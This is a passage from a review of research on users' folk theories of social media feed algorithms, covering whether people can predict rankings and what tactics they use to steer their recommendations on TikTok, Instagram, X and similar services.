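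Belief in engagement abuse makes people hesitate to respond to posts. Participants wanted to correct posts that spread stigma about mental illness, but feared that commenting would bring them more posts like them. Their fear is reasonable under X's published formula, in which a predicted reply raises a post's score whether or not the reply is friendly. If enough people reason this way, the replies under a bad post will come disproportionately from people who like it.

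Milton and colleagues use the term entanglement for the state in which people can't connect what they do, what the feed does next and how it makes them feel. They build on the design theorist Don Norman's action cycle, in which a person has a goal, acts on a device, and checks the result against the goal. The cycle can fail when people try to act. Participants could not find a feature that did what they wanted (hiding), had to guess between several (guessing), or found that one action stood for many intentions (flattening), as when people click on something because they love it or because they hate it. The cycle can also fail when people check the result, for instance when they press a button and see no change.

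The workshops were group discussions, so participants may have picked up theories from one another, as people do online. The researchers wrote down paraphrases instead of recording the discussions. There was also no comparison group, so the workshops can't show whether people with mental illness hold these beliefs more often than others do, though they may have more reason to mind what they think their feeds are doing.

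The young people in *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, who had experience of eating disorders, were more pessimistic. They believed that watching one or two TikTok videos about eating disorders would start a flow that they could not stop. Some had sought out such videos from morbid curiosity, knowing how the algorithm would respond, and still felt powerless to get away afterwards. Their theory is a version of personal engagement in which users can bring content into their feeds by watching it but cannot then get rid of it.

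### How much control, and over whose feed

Prenga and Horneber (2025), in *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm*, interviewed 20 Instagram users of varied ages and nationalities to see whether the five Norwegian theories held for a personalised service. They found all five and added three. Some users saw the algorithm as controllable, meaning they could influence or manage it. Others saw it as representative, meaning a feed reveals something of its owner's interests and identity and can help others understand that person. Some also saw it as influential, meaning it affects what people think and do.

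Believing the controllable theory encourages people to train their feeds, and believing the influential theory gives them a reason to limit what they look at. Someone who holds the representative theory might ask to see a date's Explore page, and might tidy their own first. Prenga and Horneber take these three additions as evidence that personalised social media differs in kind from other media. But all three resemble beliefs already mentioned, such as personal engagement on Facebook and the mirror on TikTok. The Norwegian list lacks them, but it came from short written answers about media in general, and an interviewer asking about one app is more likely to draw them out.

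People also differ in whose behaviour they think shapes their feeds. In 2024 a researcher interviewed 30 social media users in India, most of them upper-middle-class people in Delhi who mainly used Instagram. Most held the personal engagement theory, but some thought their friends' activity shaped their feeds too. One woman complained that watching a funny video from a friend would "completely change the algorithm". Another worried that her searches would turn up in other people's feeds, as theirs did in hers. Someone who holds this relational view might leave a friend's video unopened, or think twice before searching for something private.

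The researcher connects the relational view with the importance of interdependence in Indian culture. Culture may be part of the explanation, but the study had no comparison group from another country. The relational view is also a fair description of how recommenders work, and one of the young Americans DeVito and colleagues interviewed had also noticed a friend's influence on the feed. Indian users may have been describing something that researchers elsewhere had asked about less.

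Many participants also believed that Google searches affected Instagram, and some suspected that their WhatsApp messages or spoken conversations did too. The similar theory that algorithms communicate with each other found little support in the German survey. The difference could reflect the country, the years between the studies, or the wording, since "Instagram knows what I searched for" describes a common experience and "algorithms communicate with each other" sounds like a technical claim. Meta owns both Instagram and WhatsApp, so the suspicion about messages is easy to understand, whether or not it is true. People who hold these suspicions can protect themselves only by watching what they write and say outside the app, because no feed setting applies there.

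Participants disagreed most about how much control users have over their feeds. Some, particularly younger ones, felt they had almost none. A few held users entirely responsible for their feeds, and one explained this through karma, the idea that what happens to you follows from your own actions. Another compared Instagram's predictions to a *kundli*, a Vedic birth chart, which suggests that the feed is already decided. Most thought the company and the user both had some power, and that steering the feed took constant attention to what they watched, liked and skipped.

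## How accurate people's models are and which algorithms they can predict

The folk-theory studies described so far rarely checked whether people's beliefs were right. Some researchers had other aims, and others had nothing to check the beliefs against. Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues (2020), in *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*, interviewed 18 people in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany who watched YouTube videos but did not make them. Participants generally knew that an algorithm recommended videos to them but understood little about how. The researchers ruled out measuring the accuracy of participants' mental models because too little was publicly known about YouTube's system to check them against. They added that even the people who train such systems cannot explain them completely.

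X has since removed part of this obstacle for its own service by publishing its code and weights. A more general solution is to ask people what a system will do and count how often they are right, without examining how it works inside.

### Predicting a system and knowing its insides

Researchers who study explanations of AI call this kind of test forward simulation. They give a person an input and ask what the system will do with it. When two answers are equally likely, guessing is right 50% of the time, and a score well above that suggests some grasp of the system's behaviour. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) distinguishes this from counterfactual simulation, in which people predict what the system will do after the input changes. For a video feed, a forward question is "Which of these two videos will come first?", and a counterfactual question is "Would this video still come first if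 I stopped watching videos like it?" The second is closer to what someone needs to know to steer a feed, but the prediction experiments below all use forward questions, which are easier to ask and score.

Knowing how a system works does not guarantee a good prediction, and too much detail can get in the way. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 998 people to guess the prices a simple model would predict for New York apartments. The model multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results, the same form of arithmetic as X's ranking score. Some participants had a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had a version with eight. Half of each group could see the weights.

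People guessed the model's apartment prices best when they saw two features and their weights, and worst when they saw all eight weights, although they could then have worked out the exact price with a calculator. The researchers had not planned to compare people who saw eight weights with people who saw none, but the eight-weight group also did worse in a second experiment with new participants. The researchers attributed this to information overload. Seeing the weights also made people less likely to correct the model when it overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

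### Twenty-five algorithms to predict

Popowski and colleagues investigated which feed algorithms people can predict, regardless of how the algorithms work internally. In their account, a person forms a mental model by noticing what the system responds to, combining these observations into an idea, and applying the idea to a new case. For each step, the researchers propose a condition that the algorithm has to meet.

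Popowski and colleagues claim that people can accurately predict an algorithm if and only if it is *available*, *compact* and *aligned*. An algorithm is available if the concept behind it comes readily to mind when people look at the feed. It is compact if people can think of what it does as a single idea. That idea may have several parts, as "engagement" does, provided people are used to thinking of them together. It is aligned if a person who applied the same concept would get the same results. A complex algorithm can still be predictable. For example, people can predict the answers of a neural network that tells cats from dogs, even though they can't follow its calculations, because they sort the pictures the same way.

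Four of the algorithms they built show how the conditions work:

| Algorithm | How it ranks posts | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | Most likes first | None |
| First-person pronouns | Most uses of words such as "I" and "we" first | Available |
| Split quality | Favours good writing or bad writing, depending on whether the post has more likes than the median | Compact |
| Noisy likes | Most likes first, but with some posts swapped at random | Aligned |

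The researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned about 50 to each of 25 algorithms. Each person studied a feed of 12 political posts from X. The feed showed each post's text, date and counts of likes, replies, retweets and views. Six posts came from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and six from the bottom eighth. Participants read on a banner between the two groups that users of a real feed would probably never see the lower posts. They had to study the feed for at least a minute and could view more posts.

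Participants then answered ten practice questions, choosing which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher and learning each time whether they were right. Next, they answered thirty test questions without feedback, earning ten cents for each correct answer beyond the fifteenth. Finally, they described in their own words how they thought the algorithm worked.

Participants chose correctly 85% of the time on average for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% of the time for the other twenty, where guessing would give 50%. They scored 79.6% on the hardest of the five to predict and 61.6% on the easiest of the rest. One of the five ranked posts by severe toxicity, using a deep learning model that real services use for moderation. Counting commas takes far less computation, but participants predicted a ranking based on commas little better than chance, presumably because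 hardly anyone thinks about punctuation when reading a political post.

Popowski and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up the effects of several factors on the odds of a correct answer, to separate the effects of the conditions. Their estimates imply that a typical participant would score about 48% on an algorithm that met none of the conditions. The separate effects of the three conditions and of each pair raise this only to about 57%. A further effect, which applies only when all three conditions hold, raises it to about 89%. (The actual average is a little lower than 89% because participants differed and nobody can score above 100%.) None of the smaller effects was statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out modest ones.

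Two of the researchers also rated how well each participant's description matched the real algorithm. People with a complete match predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly, and people with no match 55%. Those who found the rule had little trouble applying it, so most failures came from not finding it. Popowski and colleagues report that 61% of participants with a qualifying algorithm had a largely or completely correct model, compared with fewer than 1% of the others. The 61% is hard to reconcile with their count of 125 people with such models, which would be about half of the group if each of the five algorithms had about 50 participants, but either share is far higher than the other group's.

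People who did not find the rule mostly guessed factors they already associated with social media or politics. Of the participants whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% believed it used engagement. Smaller shares wrongly suspected the time of posting (19%) or a post's political leaning (17%).

More than 50 people described starting with one factor, then adding another after getting a practice question wrong. One ended up with views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden, but did not say how these combined. A model like that is hard to disprove, because some combination of its factors would fit almost any feed, and it is just as hard to use. People whose wrong models had several factors predicted about as badly as those whose wrong models had one. Popowski and colleagues suggest that people who hold several folk theories at once may be doing the same thing, keeping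 each theory available because none explains everything.

### Right predictions from wrong models

A high score does not prove that someone has found the rule. Many people in the Likes condition thought that replies, retweets or views also counted, and they still predicted well. When the researchers compared posts from the top and bottom of the Likes ranking, replies, retweets and views each put the posts in the same order as likes every time. If two rules agree on 80% of pairs, a person who consistently applies the wrong one will score 80%. Writing quality and low toxicity agreed on 85% of pairs, so a participant could do well on the writing-quality feed by putting the less toxic post first.

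Some 8% of participants scored at least 80% with a model that matched the real algorithm poorly or not at all. One participant's algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views, but she put the post with fewer words first and got 87% right. Two people with the pronoun algorithm were nearly perfect using a rule that moved posts down if they were 15, 16 or 17 days old.

Whether such a model keeps working depends on why the two features go together. Popular posts get both likes and replies, and very likely will continue to. The link between pronouns and dates was probably a coincidence in the posts studied and would not hold in a new set.

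Even a lasting correlation is of little use to someone who wants to change the ranking. Suppose a feed ranks posts by likes alone, and posts with more likes also tend to get more replies. Someone who thinks replies decide the order will predict it correctly, but replying to a friend's post won't move it up. The forward test can't distinguish this person from someone who knows that only likes count, though a counterfactual test could.

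In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between predicting and explaining in a task unrelated to social media. Participants looked at a jagged line on a graph, with a highlight over the stretch that a simulated AI had used, and predicted whether the AI would label the line A or B. A peak in that stretch meant A and a valley meant B. Of the 51 people who saw fully accurate highlights, 23 predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly. Only 12 of these 23 named the real rule. Nine named a wrong one, and two reported no pattern.

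Baer and colleagues point out that some of them may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. The same could be true of a few people in the feed experiment, although "it goes by likes" is much easier to say than a rule about bumps on an unlabelled graph.

People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor substitute for either measure. Other participants in the graph study saw highlights that were partly in the wrong place. The two groups with the least accurate highlights predicted only 53% to 54% of the labels correctly, yet nearly 40% of the people in them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw fully accurate highlights. Relying on these ratings would greatly overestimate what the two groups had learned.

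### How far "if and only if" holds

Popowski and colleagues claim that the three conditions are both necessary and sufficient for accurate prediction, and their results fit both parts of the claim well. But the researchers themselves decided which conditions each algorithm met, and others might have judged differently. For instance, they classed achievement as available because people often talk about how social media rewards success, and writing quality as compact because people learn at school what good writing is.

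This explanation could also become circular, because any failure to predict an algorithm can be explained by saying that its concept did not come to mind. An independent measure of what comes to mind would prevent this. The paper's appendix suggests asking people to list the rules that might determine a feed and counting how often they name the real one, but the experiment did not include such a measure.

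In an earlier version of the study, participants predicted one algorithm significantly better than chance, although the researchers had classed it as not compact. The algorithm ranked posts by likes divided by views, and many participants were using other rules that happened to give the same results. In a follow-up, the researchers chose posts for which those rules gave different results from the algorithm, and accuracy fell. They left the algorithm out of the final experiment, partly for this reason and partly because its two features may be few enough to count as compact.

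The paper reports all of this openly. The follow-up supports the researchers' explanation, but that explanation also weakens the claim. Those participants predicted the algorithm better than chance, whatever they believed about it, so people can partly predict an algorithm that fails a condition if something obvious rises and falls with it. The "only if" part is safer as a claim about finding the real rule than about predicting what the rule will do.

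Several of the failing algorithms were also ones no company would build. One subtracted twenty times a post's retweets from its likes and divided the result by its views, and another looked for odd digits in the engagement counts. Popowski and colleagues admit that some were contrived, because few useful algorithms fail every condition. They made other algorithms unaligned by swapping posts at random, which also lowers the highest score that a perfectly informed person could get.

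Choosing clear-cut cases helps test a theory, but it probably exaggerates the gap between the two groups. The researchers accept that each condition is a matter of degree, and their results support this. Participants predicted Likes significantly better than the other four qualifying algorithms, and they scored above 60% on Noisy likes despite the swaps.

The test was easier than real life in other ways. Every post was about politics, which made differences in toxicity or writing quality stand out. Each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, while someone scrolling a real feed sees only posts that ranked high. The algorithms never changed and ranked posts the same way for everyone. But participants had about twenty minutes to learn an algorithm, while users of a real service have months or years.

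*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial check using people's own feeds. (Michael Bernstein worked on both this study and the one with 25 algorithms.) Each of 141 X users completed four trials, each using a fresh sample of up to about 270 posts from their For You feed. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed 19 values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. In each trial, participants saw two feeds of 20 posts side by side, one in X's order and the other ranked by a single value that mattered to them, and had to say which was which.

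Participants were right in 76.1% of trials, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 100% for the preservation of nature to 47.1% for "interpersonal conformity", which means not upsetting or harming other people. The 564 trials covered 19 values, or about 30 trials per value on average, so the highest and lowest figures are imprecise. In a second experiment, 250 people set their own weights for the values. They found it harder to recognise the resulting feed as they combined more values, although this effect levelled off.

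One would expect that decline if compactness matters, and it appeared with posts from people's real feeds. But in the first experiment, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues told participants which value to look for, so they skipped the step at which most people in the other study had failed. Picking out a whole feed is also a different task from predicting the order of two posts.

### A feed built from many hidden signals

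No participant in the experiment with 25 algorithms had to predict a working commercial feed, but the theory suggests that people would find it hard. Nobody outside a company has a clear idea of the particular mix of factors its feed uses. People are left with either a loose list of factors or a general notion of popularity, and neither will reproduce the company's ranking. Popowski and colleagues think availability is not the main problem, because most people have heard that feeds run on engagement, and engagement counts appear under every post.

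The researchers may overstate availability, though. They give dwell time as an example of a hidden feature, and the counts shown under a post are not the predictions that X uses to rank it.

Publishing the weights helps outsiders study the system but does not make the feed predictable for its readers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave people every input and only eight weights, and that was already too much information for them. A user of X would face many more weights and would not have the predictions they are multiplied by.

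People would probably still do better than chance. Most commercial feeds do use engagement, so the assumption that misled 44% of participants would be correct there. Likes, replies and views tend to rise together, so even someone with a crude model might be able to tell a post near the top from one the system would never show.

It would be much less useful for comparing two posts that both rank high. In the invented example from the start, a person who thinks the feed favours whatever they are likely to "like" would expect the friend's photo to come first, but the quarrelsome video would rank above it because of the predicted comments.

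How personalization would affect these results is an open question. Popowski and colleagues suspect that it could make a feed easier to predict, because "it picks what I like" is a simple idea that comes to mind easily and may often be right. That idea would fail on posts that people watch or argue with but do not like, since an engagement formula rewards those reactions too. It might therefore work well for someone who reacts mostly to posts they like, but it would keep failing for someone who often argues with posts.

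In all of these tests, people predict or recognise a ranking that already exists. A person trying to steer a feed has to predict how it will change after a like, a skip or a search, but none of the 25 algorithms responded to anything participants did. Popowski and colleagues propose that later experiments test whether people understand an algorithm well enough to change their feed in the way they intend.

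## What individuals do to change their recommendations

Many people try to change their feeds even though they can't predict them well. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) asked people who had just taken part in a music experiment whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. Nearly half described strategic behaviour, which means responding to an item partly to change later recommendations. The question included examples, such as giving a song a thumbs-up to get similar songs, which may have prompted some answers. But participants also changed their behaviour during the experiment to suit what they thought the algorithm tracked. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) likewise reports that a majority of its survey respondents had acted strategically.

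Their tactics differ in what people do with the signals a recommender learns from:

| Approach | Examples | Belief behind it | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving signals | Liking, searching, rewatching, following | The system treats attention as interest | More of the same |
| Withholding signals | Skipping fast, not clicking something one enjoys, staying away from the app | Attention counts even when it isn't approval | Less of the same |
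| Correcting signals | "Not interested", keyword filters, blocking, deleting history, resets | The system has drawn a wrong conclusion that the user can cancel | The topic goes away |
| Separating signals | Private browsing, several accounts | Each account or session has its own profile | One interest doesn't spill into the rest |

### Ordinary behaviour as deliberate feedback

Many of these tactics need no special button. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* that people now give many implicit signals on purpose, although researchers who build recommenders have usually assumed that people give them without meaning to.

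Researchers interviewed 34 users of Chinese services between December 2022 and April 2023. Twenty-nine used Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and 24 used Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), which shows a page of posts to choose from. Twenty-five participants were aged 18 to 25. The researchers asked participants what they did on these services, how they thought the algorithms worked, and how they tried to get or avoid particular content.

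Li and colleagues first sorted the answers without fixed categories, and then compared the result with the usual division into explicit and implicit feedback. The division didn't fit, because participants described clicking, searching and skipping as ways of telling the system something. The researchers therefore kept explicit feedback as one category and split implicit feedback in two:

- *Intentional implicit feedback* is ordinary behaviour that a person uses to influence recommendations, such as swiping past a video quickly so that the system will notice.
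- *Unintentional implicit feedback* is ordinary behaviour without that aim, such as saving a recipe to cook later.

The same action can fall into either implicit category, depending on why the person did it. Li and colleagues also count likes and follows as implicit because participants mostly used them to show appreciation, even though services offer them as ways to state a preference.

Participants most often mentioned using "Not interested" to influence their feeds (21 people), followed by deliberately ignoring or swiping past posts (20), searching for something new (19), and clicking on posts (14). Only four mentioned adjusting how long they looked at posts, and only two mentioned liking posts for this purpose.

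The researchers then counted how often each behaviour came up together with each purpose, counting a pairing once per person. Changing the feed was the purpose in 44 of the 58 pairings that involved intentional implicit feedback (75.9%) and in 31 of the 35 that involved explicit feedback (88.6%). Unintentional implicit feedback went mostly with simply looking at content (63 of 105, or 60%). The 75.9% tells us little, since the researchers had defined intentional implicit feedback by its aim of influencing recommendations. The breakdown by more specific aims is more informative:

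| What the person wanted | Intentional implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| More relevant recommendations | 18 | 14 |
| More variety | 24 | 5 |
| Less inappropriate content | 2 | 10 |
| Privacy | 0 | 2 |

People who wanted variety mostly searched for new topics, while people who wanted to be rid of something offensive or full of advertising used the "Not interested" button. One likely reason is that the button lets users reject a post but not choose what replaces it. The numbers are small, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their recruitment probably favoured engaged and educated users, so the study can't show how common each tactic is. It does show that people may swipe or search in order to influence what they are shown. Many of these participants were more calculated than TikTok advises users to be. Kaplan and colleagues quote the company's advice that the best way to shape the feed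 is to "simply use and enjoy the app".

### Giving signals

People who give signals act on the personal engagement theory. One man in Li and colleagues' study watched videos about snowboarding, his new interest, for longer than videos about badminton, which the service had already identified as an interest of his. A woman followed 6,000 accounts without caring who ran them, because she expected the algorithm to show her their posts and similar ones. Another participant talked loudly about chosen topics so that the app would pick up what they said.

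Likes are a less reliable way to ask for more of something, because some people use them as bookmarks and the service records the same tap either way. Kang and Lou (2022), in *AI agency vs. human agency*, interviewed 25 TikTok users in Singapore, one of whom liked videos to find them again later and said they were "not necessarily videos that I love".

Searching seems to change recommendations more than people intend. Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users about videos they wanted to stop seeing. One said that a single search could fill the feed with a topic for five weeks. Another had lent his phone to a friend, who looked up a health problem, and he had been seeing videos tagged #antibiotics ever since.

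Yet people who search to change their feeds can find that searching has too little effect. One woman in Li and colleagues' study had often searched for the anime series *Haikyuu!!* and clicked on posts about it. When she moved on to another series and searched for that, *Haikyuu!!* posts kept appearing. Perhaps her months of clicks outweighed the new searches. A search can also bring unwanted posts on related topics. A woman looking for exam centres got posts about good-luck rituals, which she didn't believe in but which made her anxious.

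### Withholding signals

If the system treats attention as interest, looking at something can bring users more of it than they want. Cen and colleagues give the example of someone who would enjoy a cat video but expects that watching it will bring nothing but cats. What this person does depends on what they believe the system tracks. Someone who thinks it measures dwell time may cut the video short, while someone who thinks it counts only likes and comments can watch to the end without leaving either. Some people in the survey said they ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many of them, though they couldn't check whether this improved their feed.

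Skipping something unwanted is much easier, and on TikTok it takes no extra effort because people already swipe to move through the app. Nine of Vera and Ghosh's 14 participants scrolled away quickly, which made it the most common tactic in that study. All nine stressed speed because they believed that even a few seconds might count as interest.

Some people swipe quickly past a post instead of pressing a button, out of consideration for others. One woman in Li and colleagues' study thought that if many people marked a post "Not interested", it might not reach those who needed it. Her worry has a basis, because recommenders use some people's responses to predict other people's, though one press among millions can hardly matter. In Vera and Ghosh's study, the man with the antibiotics videos wanted to block the accounts that posted them. His wife, who made videos herself and shared his account,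 asked him not to because it wasn't the creators' fault.

The most drastic way to withhold signals is to stop using the service. Twelve of Li and colleagues' participants took a break from a service or switched to another when their feeds became repetitive or no longer matched their interests, and one described this as letting the system "cool down". A man who had watched a couple of videos about OpenAI found his feed full of videos about AI, left the app alone, and saw fewer of them when he returned. His break may have caused the drop, but the interviews took place in the months after ChatGPT's release, when people were probably posting a great deal about AI, and he would also have seen fewer videos if people had started posting less about it.

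### Correcting signals

Someone who presses "Not interested" thinks the system is wrong about their interests and expects it to stop showing the topic. Several participants in Li and colleagues' study found that this took repeated presses. One watched a long video to the end, then had to reject several related posts to undo the effect. Another noticed that closely related posts stopped while loosely related ones continued, and began using the button less. She suspected that the platform reduced a topic slightly to see whether she noticed, and reduced it further only if she kept complaining. The same pattern could occur if the system needed several presses to identify which feature of a post she disliked.

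Other corrections fail because they cover less than the user intends. One of Vera and Ghosh's participants was tired of wedding videos and set TikTok's keyword filter to exclude words such as "marriage", "engaged", "bride" and "bridesmaids". The filter removed videos with those words, but wedding videos with other hashtags still appeared. The participant had expected the algorithm to infer the topic from the list and avoid all of it.

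Blocking is similarly limited because it applies to one account at a time. One woman pointed out that each unwanted video came from a different creator, so she would have had to block all of them. A man blocked one creator, who then reappeared under other accounts.

Another participant reported bigoted videos because they believed this would train the algorithm to show fewer like them. Reports are meant for moderators, but the belief has some basis, since X's published ranking code includes the predicted chance that a user will report a post. TikTok may or may not use reports this way.

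Some people try to start again with their recommendations. In Dai, Hajiyeva and colleagues' *Taming TikTok* (2025), a pilot study of ten TikTok users of colour aged 19 to 27, two participants had deliberately reset their algorithm. One described doing this by scrolling past one video after another, which withholds new signals without erasing the old ones. Deleting a watch history would remove some of the evidence behind an algorithm's wrong conclusion about a user, but neither Li and colleagues nor Vera and Ghosh list it among the things their participants did.

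Three of Li and colleagues' participants went further and switched off personalization on Xiaohongshu because they worried about privacy or becoming addicted. The app then ordered their feeds without using a profile of them. All three eventually turned personalization back on because they found the other feed much less relevant and engaging. One man said he used the app much less in the meantime, which might count as success for someone trying to avoid addiction, but he concluded that personalization saved him time.

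### Separating signals

People who use private browsing or extra accounts believe that a service keeps a profile for each account or session, and they want to watch something without letting it affect their other recommendations. Some of the people Cen and colleagues surveyed used a browser's private mode for this, and others kept several accounts for different "moods". Some also hid their preferences to avoid being "pigeonholed".

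YouTube says that in Incognito mode, the account's history does not influence the session and the session is not added to the history. A writer for Android Authority used Incognito to keep passing interests, such as choosing a lawnmower, out of the recommendations. But the mode doesn't save history, allow playlists or include the benefits of a paid subscription, so the writer had to watch advertisements despite paying to avoid them. The writer recommends creating multiple YouTube channels instead.

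People can also open a new account to abandon a profile that has gone wrong. One woman in Kang and Lou's study got a properly "trained" algorithm only on her third TikTok account. The first two never produced an interesting feed. She may have learned how to train the third, or been luckier with its first videos.

People sometimes benefit from combining their viewing histories. For families who want more Kyrgyz-language content than platforms recommend to them, *Empire Amplifier* (2026) suggests that parents and other caregivers share a device with the rest of the family instead of buying separate ones. The adults' history of watching videos in Kyrgyz then shapes what the children see. The antibiotics videos came from unwanted mixing of the same kind.

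### When the feed does not change

When users repeatedly try to remove a topic from their recommendations and fail, Vera and Ghosh call it *algorithmic persistence*. Their clearest case is a participant who kept getting videos tagged #thatgirl, in which young women get up at five, drink green juice, exercise and do well at demanding studies or jobs. The participant felt almost ordered by the feed to live like this. They pressed "Not interested", but the videos continued, and the participant deleted their TikTok account.

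Vera and Ghosh also describe the algorithm as confining each user to a bubble and resisting attempts to leave it. Their interviews can't support that, because they did not record participants' feeds and they recruited people who were actively trying to avoid a type of video. Anyone who had easily got rid of unwanted videos was unlikely to take part. The researchers call the idea exploratory and ask for tests with automated accounts.

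Kaplan and colleagues have since run such a test on TikTok and found that both skipping videos and pressing "Not interested" reduced a topic, though it often returned once the account watched it again. This doesn't prove the participants wrong because, as Kaplan and colleagues point out, an audit may detect a change that falls well short of what users expect. If wedding videos drop from ten a day to four, the button has worked, but a user who asked for none still sees it fail four times a day.

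People also group videos in ways the system may not. A person may object to #thatgirl videos because of their pressure to be perfect, but keep watching videos about technology jobs. The participant who left TikTok thought an interest in those jobs might have led the app to recommend #thatgirl videos. To remove one kind of video and keep the other, users have only swipes and a button, neither of which lets them explain why they are rejecting a video.

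### The effort and who bears it

*How to Tame "Your" Algorithm* (Simpson, Hamann and Semaan, 2022) uses domestication theory to explain why this effort is hard to finish. The theory describes how people acquire a new technology, find a place for it in their lives, build habits around it and let it become part of how they present themselves to others. Once the technology is domesticated, people no longer need to think about it much.

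Simpson and colleagues interviewed 16 LGBTQ+ TikTok users in 2020. They enjoyed the app but never felt that they had fully domesticated it. According to CU Boulder's *CMCI researchers dive into 'dual experience' of LGBTQ users on TikTok*, they felt that one stray click, or watching the wrong video for too long, could significantly change their feeds. In the same article, Simpson says that people "have to be constantly vigilant".

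Signaling their interests to the algorithm didn't always get users the feed they wanted. An Indigenous participant followed Indigenous content and enjoyed seeing people from tribal communities, but the feed also showed her people appropriating her culture. A Black student reached gay TikTok and found that it was mostly white. In an earlier paper, *For You, or For"You"?*, Simpson and Semaan (2021) use the term *algorithmic exclusion* for experiences in which the feed violates a user's identity, and report that users developed their own practices in response.

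Eight of the ten participants in Dai and colleagues' study engaged with things they wanted more of, six searched for them, and nine avoided responding to what they didn't want, often marking it "Not interested" instead. Nine regularly saw people of colour in their feeds, but six had also met discriminatory or stereotypical content. The researchers call these tactics reactive rather than empowered, which fits, because a person can reject a racist video only after it has appeared.

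Steering probably takes more effort for people whose feeds suit them badly. Someone who gets videos insulting their group has a stronger reason to act each time than someone who gets too many lawnmower videos and can ignore them. For the Kyrgyz families, even a simple search involves extra work. *Empire Amplifier* suggests that caregivers translate a child's Russian request into Kyrgyz before typing it in. But none of these studies compared marginalised users with others, so they can't show how much more effort marginalised users make. Vera and Ghosh found frustration with unwanted videos among ordinary users too, and one user kept track of when they had followed each creator and whether the feed changed afterwards.

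### Why some people do not steer

Cen and colleagues also heard from many people who did not consciously act strategically and said they had no wish to manipulate their algorithm. Some people are content with what they get. All 25 of Kang and Lou's participants relied heavily on TikTok's main feed, and gave personalization and convenience as their main reasons. One man liked scrolling through it because it took less thought. The participants still wanted to feel that they could take control, though many seldom did.

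Active steering also fits badly with the reasons people open these apps. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) notes that people mostly look at feeds for entertainment and may not be able to say clearly what they prefer. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) adds that most controls assume a user who knows what to adjust. Someone who only feels that their feed has become dull won't know what to type into a keyword filter. Some people also don't know what they can change. Xiaohongshu lets users edit the topics they chose at the start, but participants in Li and colleagues' study either hadn't noticed this or saw no need to do it.

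Many participants in that study objected to how much the platforms seemed to know about them, but only two acted on this privacy concern. Both switched off personalization, and one of them could not tell whether it had worked.

Better tools reduce the effort but don't remove it. In the study of *Bonsai* (2025), a system for building one's own feed, the participants who put in more work generally got feeds they liked better. One of them was pleased with a feed that showed only science news but frustrated that it didn't also learn from what they did on the platform. This participant wanted more control and also wanted "to continue to be lazy in my social media experience".

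## What a recommender learns from people who are trying to train it

A recommender can easily misread someone who skips a song they enjoy or clicks "like" on one they don't. The people who build recommenders usually assume that a response to an item depends only on the item. On that assumption, a skip is evidence about the song, because the person would have skipped it whichever algorithm had chosen it. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) explicitly assumes that most users will pick whatever they like best at the time. People who swipe, search and like in order to change their feeds do not fit this description.

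### The naive and the strategic user

Cen and colleagues express the difference as a model. At each step *t*, the service recommends an item *Z*, and the person responds with some behaviour *B*, such as listening for 50 seconds and pressing "like". The person gets a value *U(Z, B)* from doing so. A naive user considers only the current item:

choose *B* to maximize *U(Z, B)*

A strategic user has a belief about how the algorithm turns past behaviour into later recommendations. They choose a way of responding that gives the highest total they can expect over *T* items:

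maximize the expected value of *U(Z₁, B₁)* + *U(Z₂, B₂)* + … + *U(Z_T, B_T)*, given that belief

When only one item is left, the two users behave the same way. People act on the belief whether or not it is true.

In the earlier cat video example, suppose watching the video is worth 1 to someone and skipping it is worth 0. They believe that if they watch it, the next ten items will be mostly cats, worth 0.2 each. If they skip it, they expect a better mixture, worth 0.5 each.

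- Watching: 1 + (10 × 0.2) = 3
- Skipping: 0 + (10 × 0.5) = 5

The person skips, and the system records a dislike of a video they would have enjoyed.

If only three more items were coming, watching would be worth 1.6 and skipping 1.5, so the same person would watch. If they believed that only likes counted, they would watch without pressing "like" and expect a total of 6, but they would get only 3 if the algorithm tracked watching. Researchers can change the number of remaining items and the person's belief without changing the video.

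### A test with a music player

Cen and colleagues studied this with music. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, leaving out those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Participants used a music player built for the study in two five-minute sessions, and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song. The player picked songs at random, so participants' actions didn't affect which songs came next. On a real service, behaviour and recommendations influence each other, which makes their effects hard to separate.

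The researchers varied only what they told people. They promised half the participants personalized recommendations at the end and told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they also randomly split the participants into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the third no new information.

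Participants who thought likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. Those with no information fell in between.

The promise of recommendations also led people to rate 3.6 more songs, make 3.0 more skips within a song's first five seconds, and click the player's other controls 6.9 more times. They spent less time on each song. They seem to have sorted through as many songs as they could to give the algorithm more data, although this meant hearing less of the songs they enjoyed. The promise led frequent users of music services to rate 4.7 more songs and infrequent users only 1.5 more, perhaps because frequent users care more about good recommendations.

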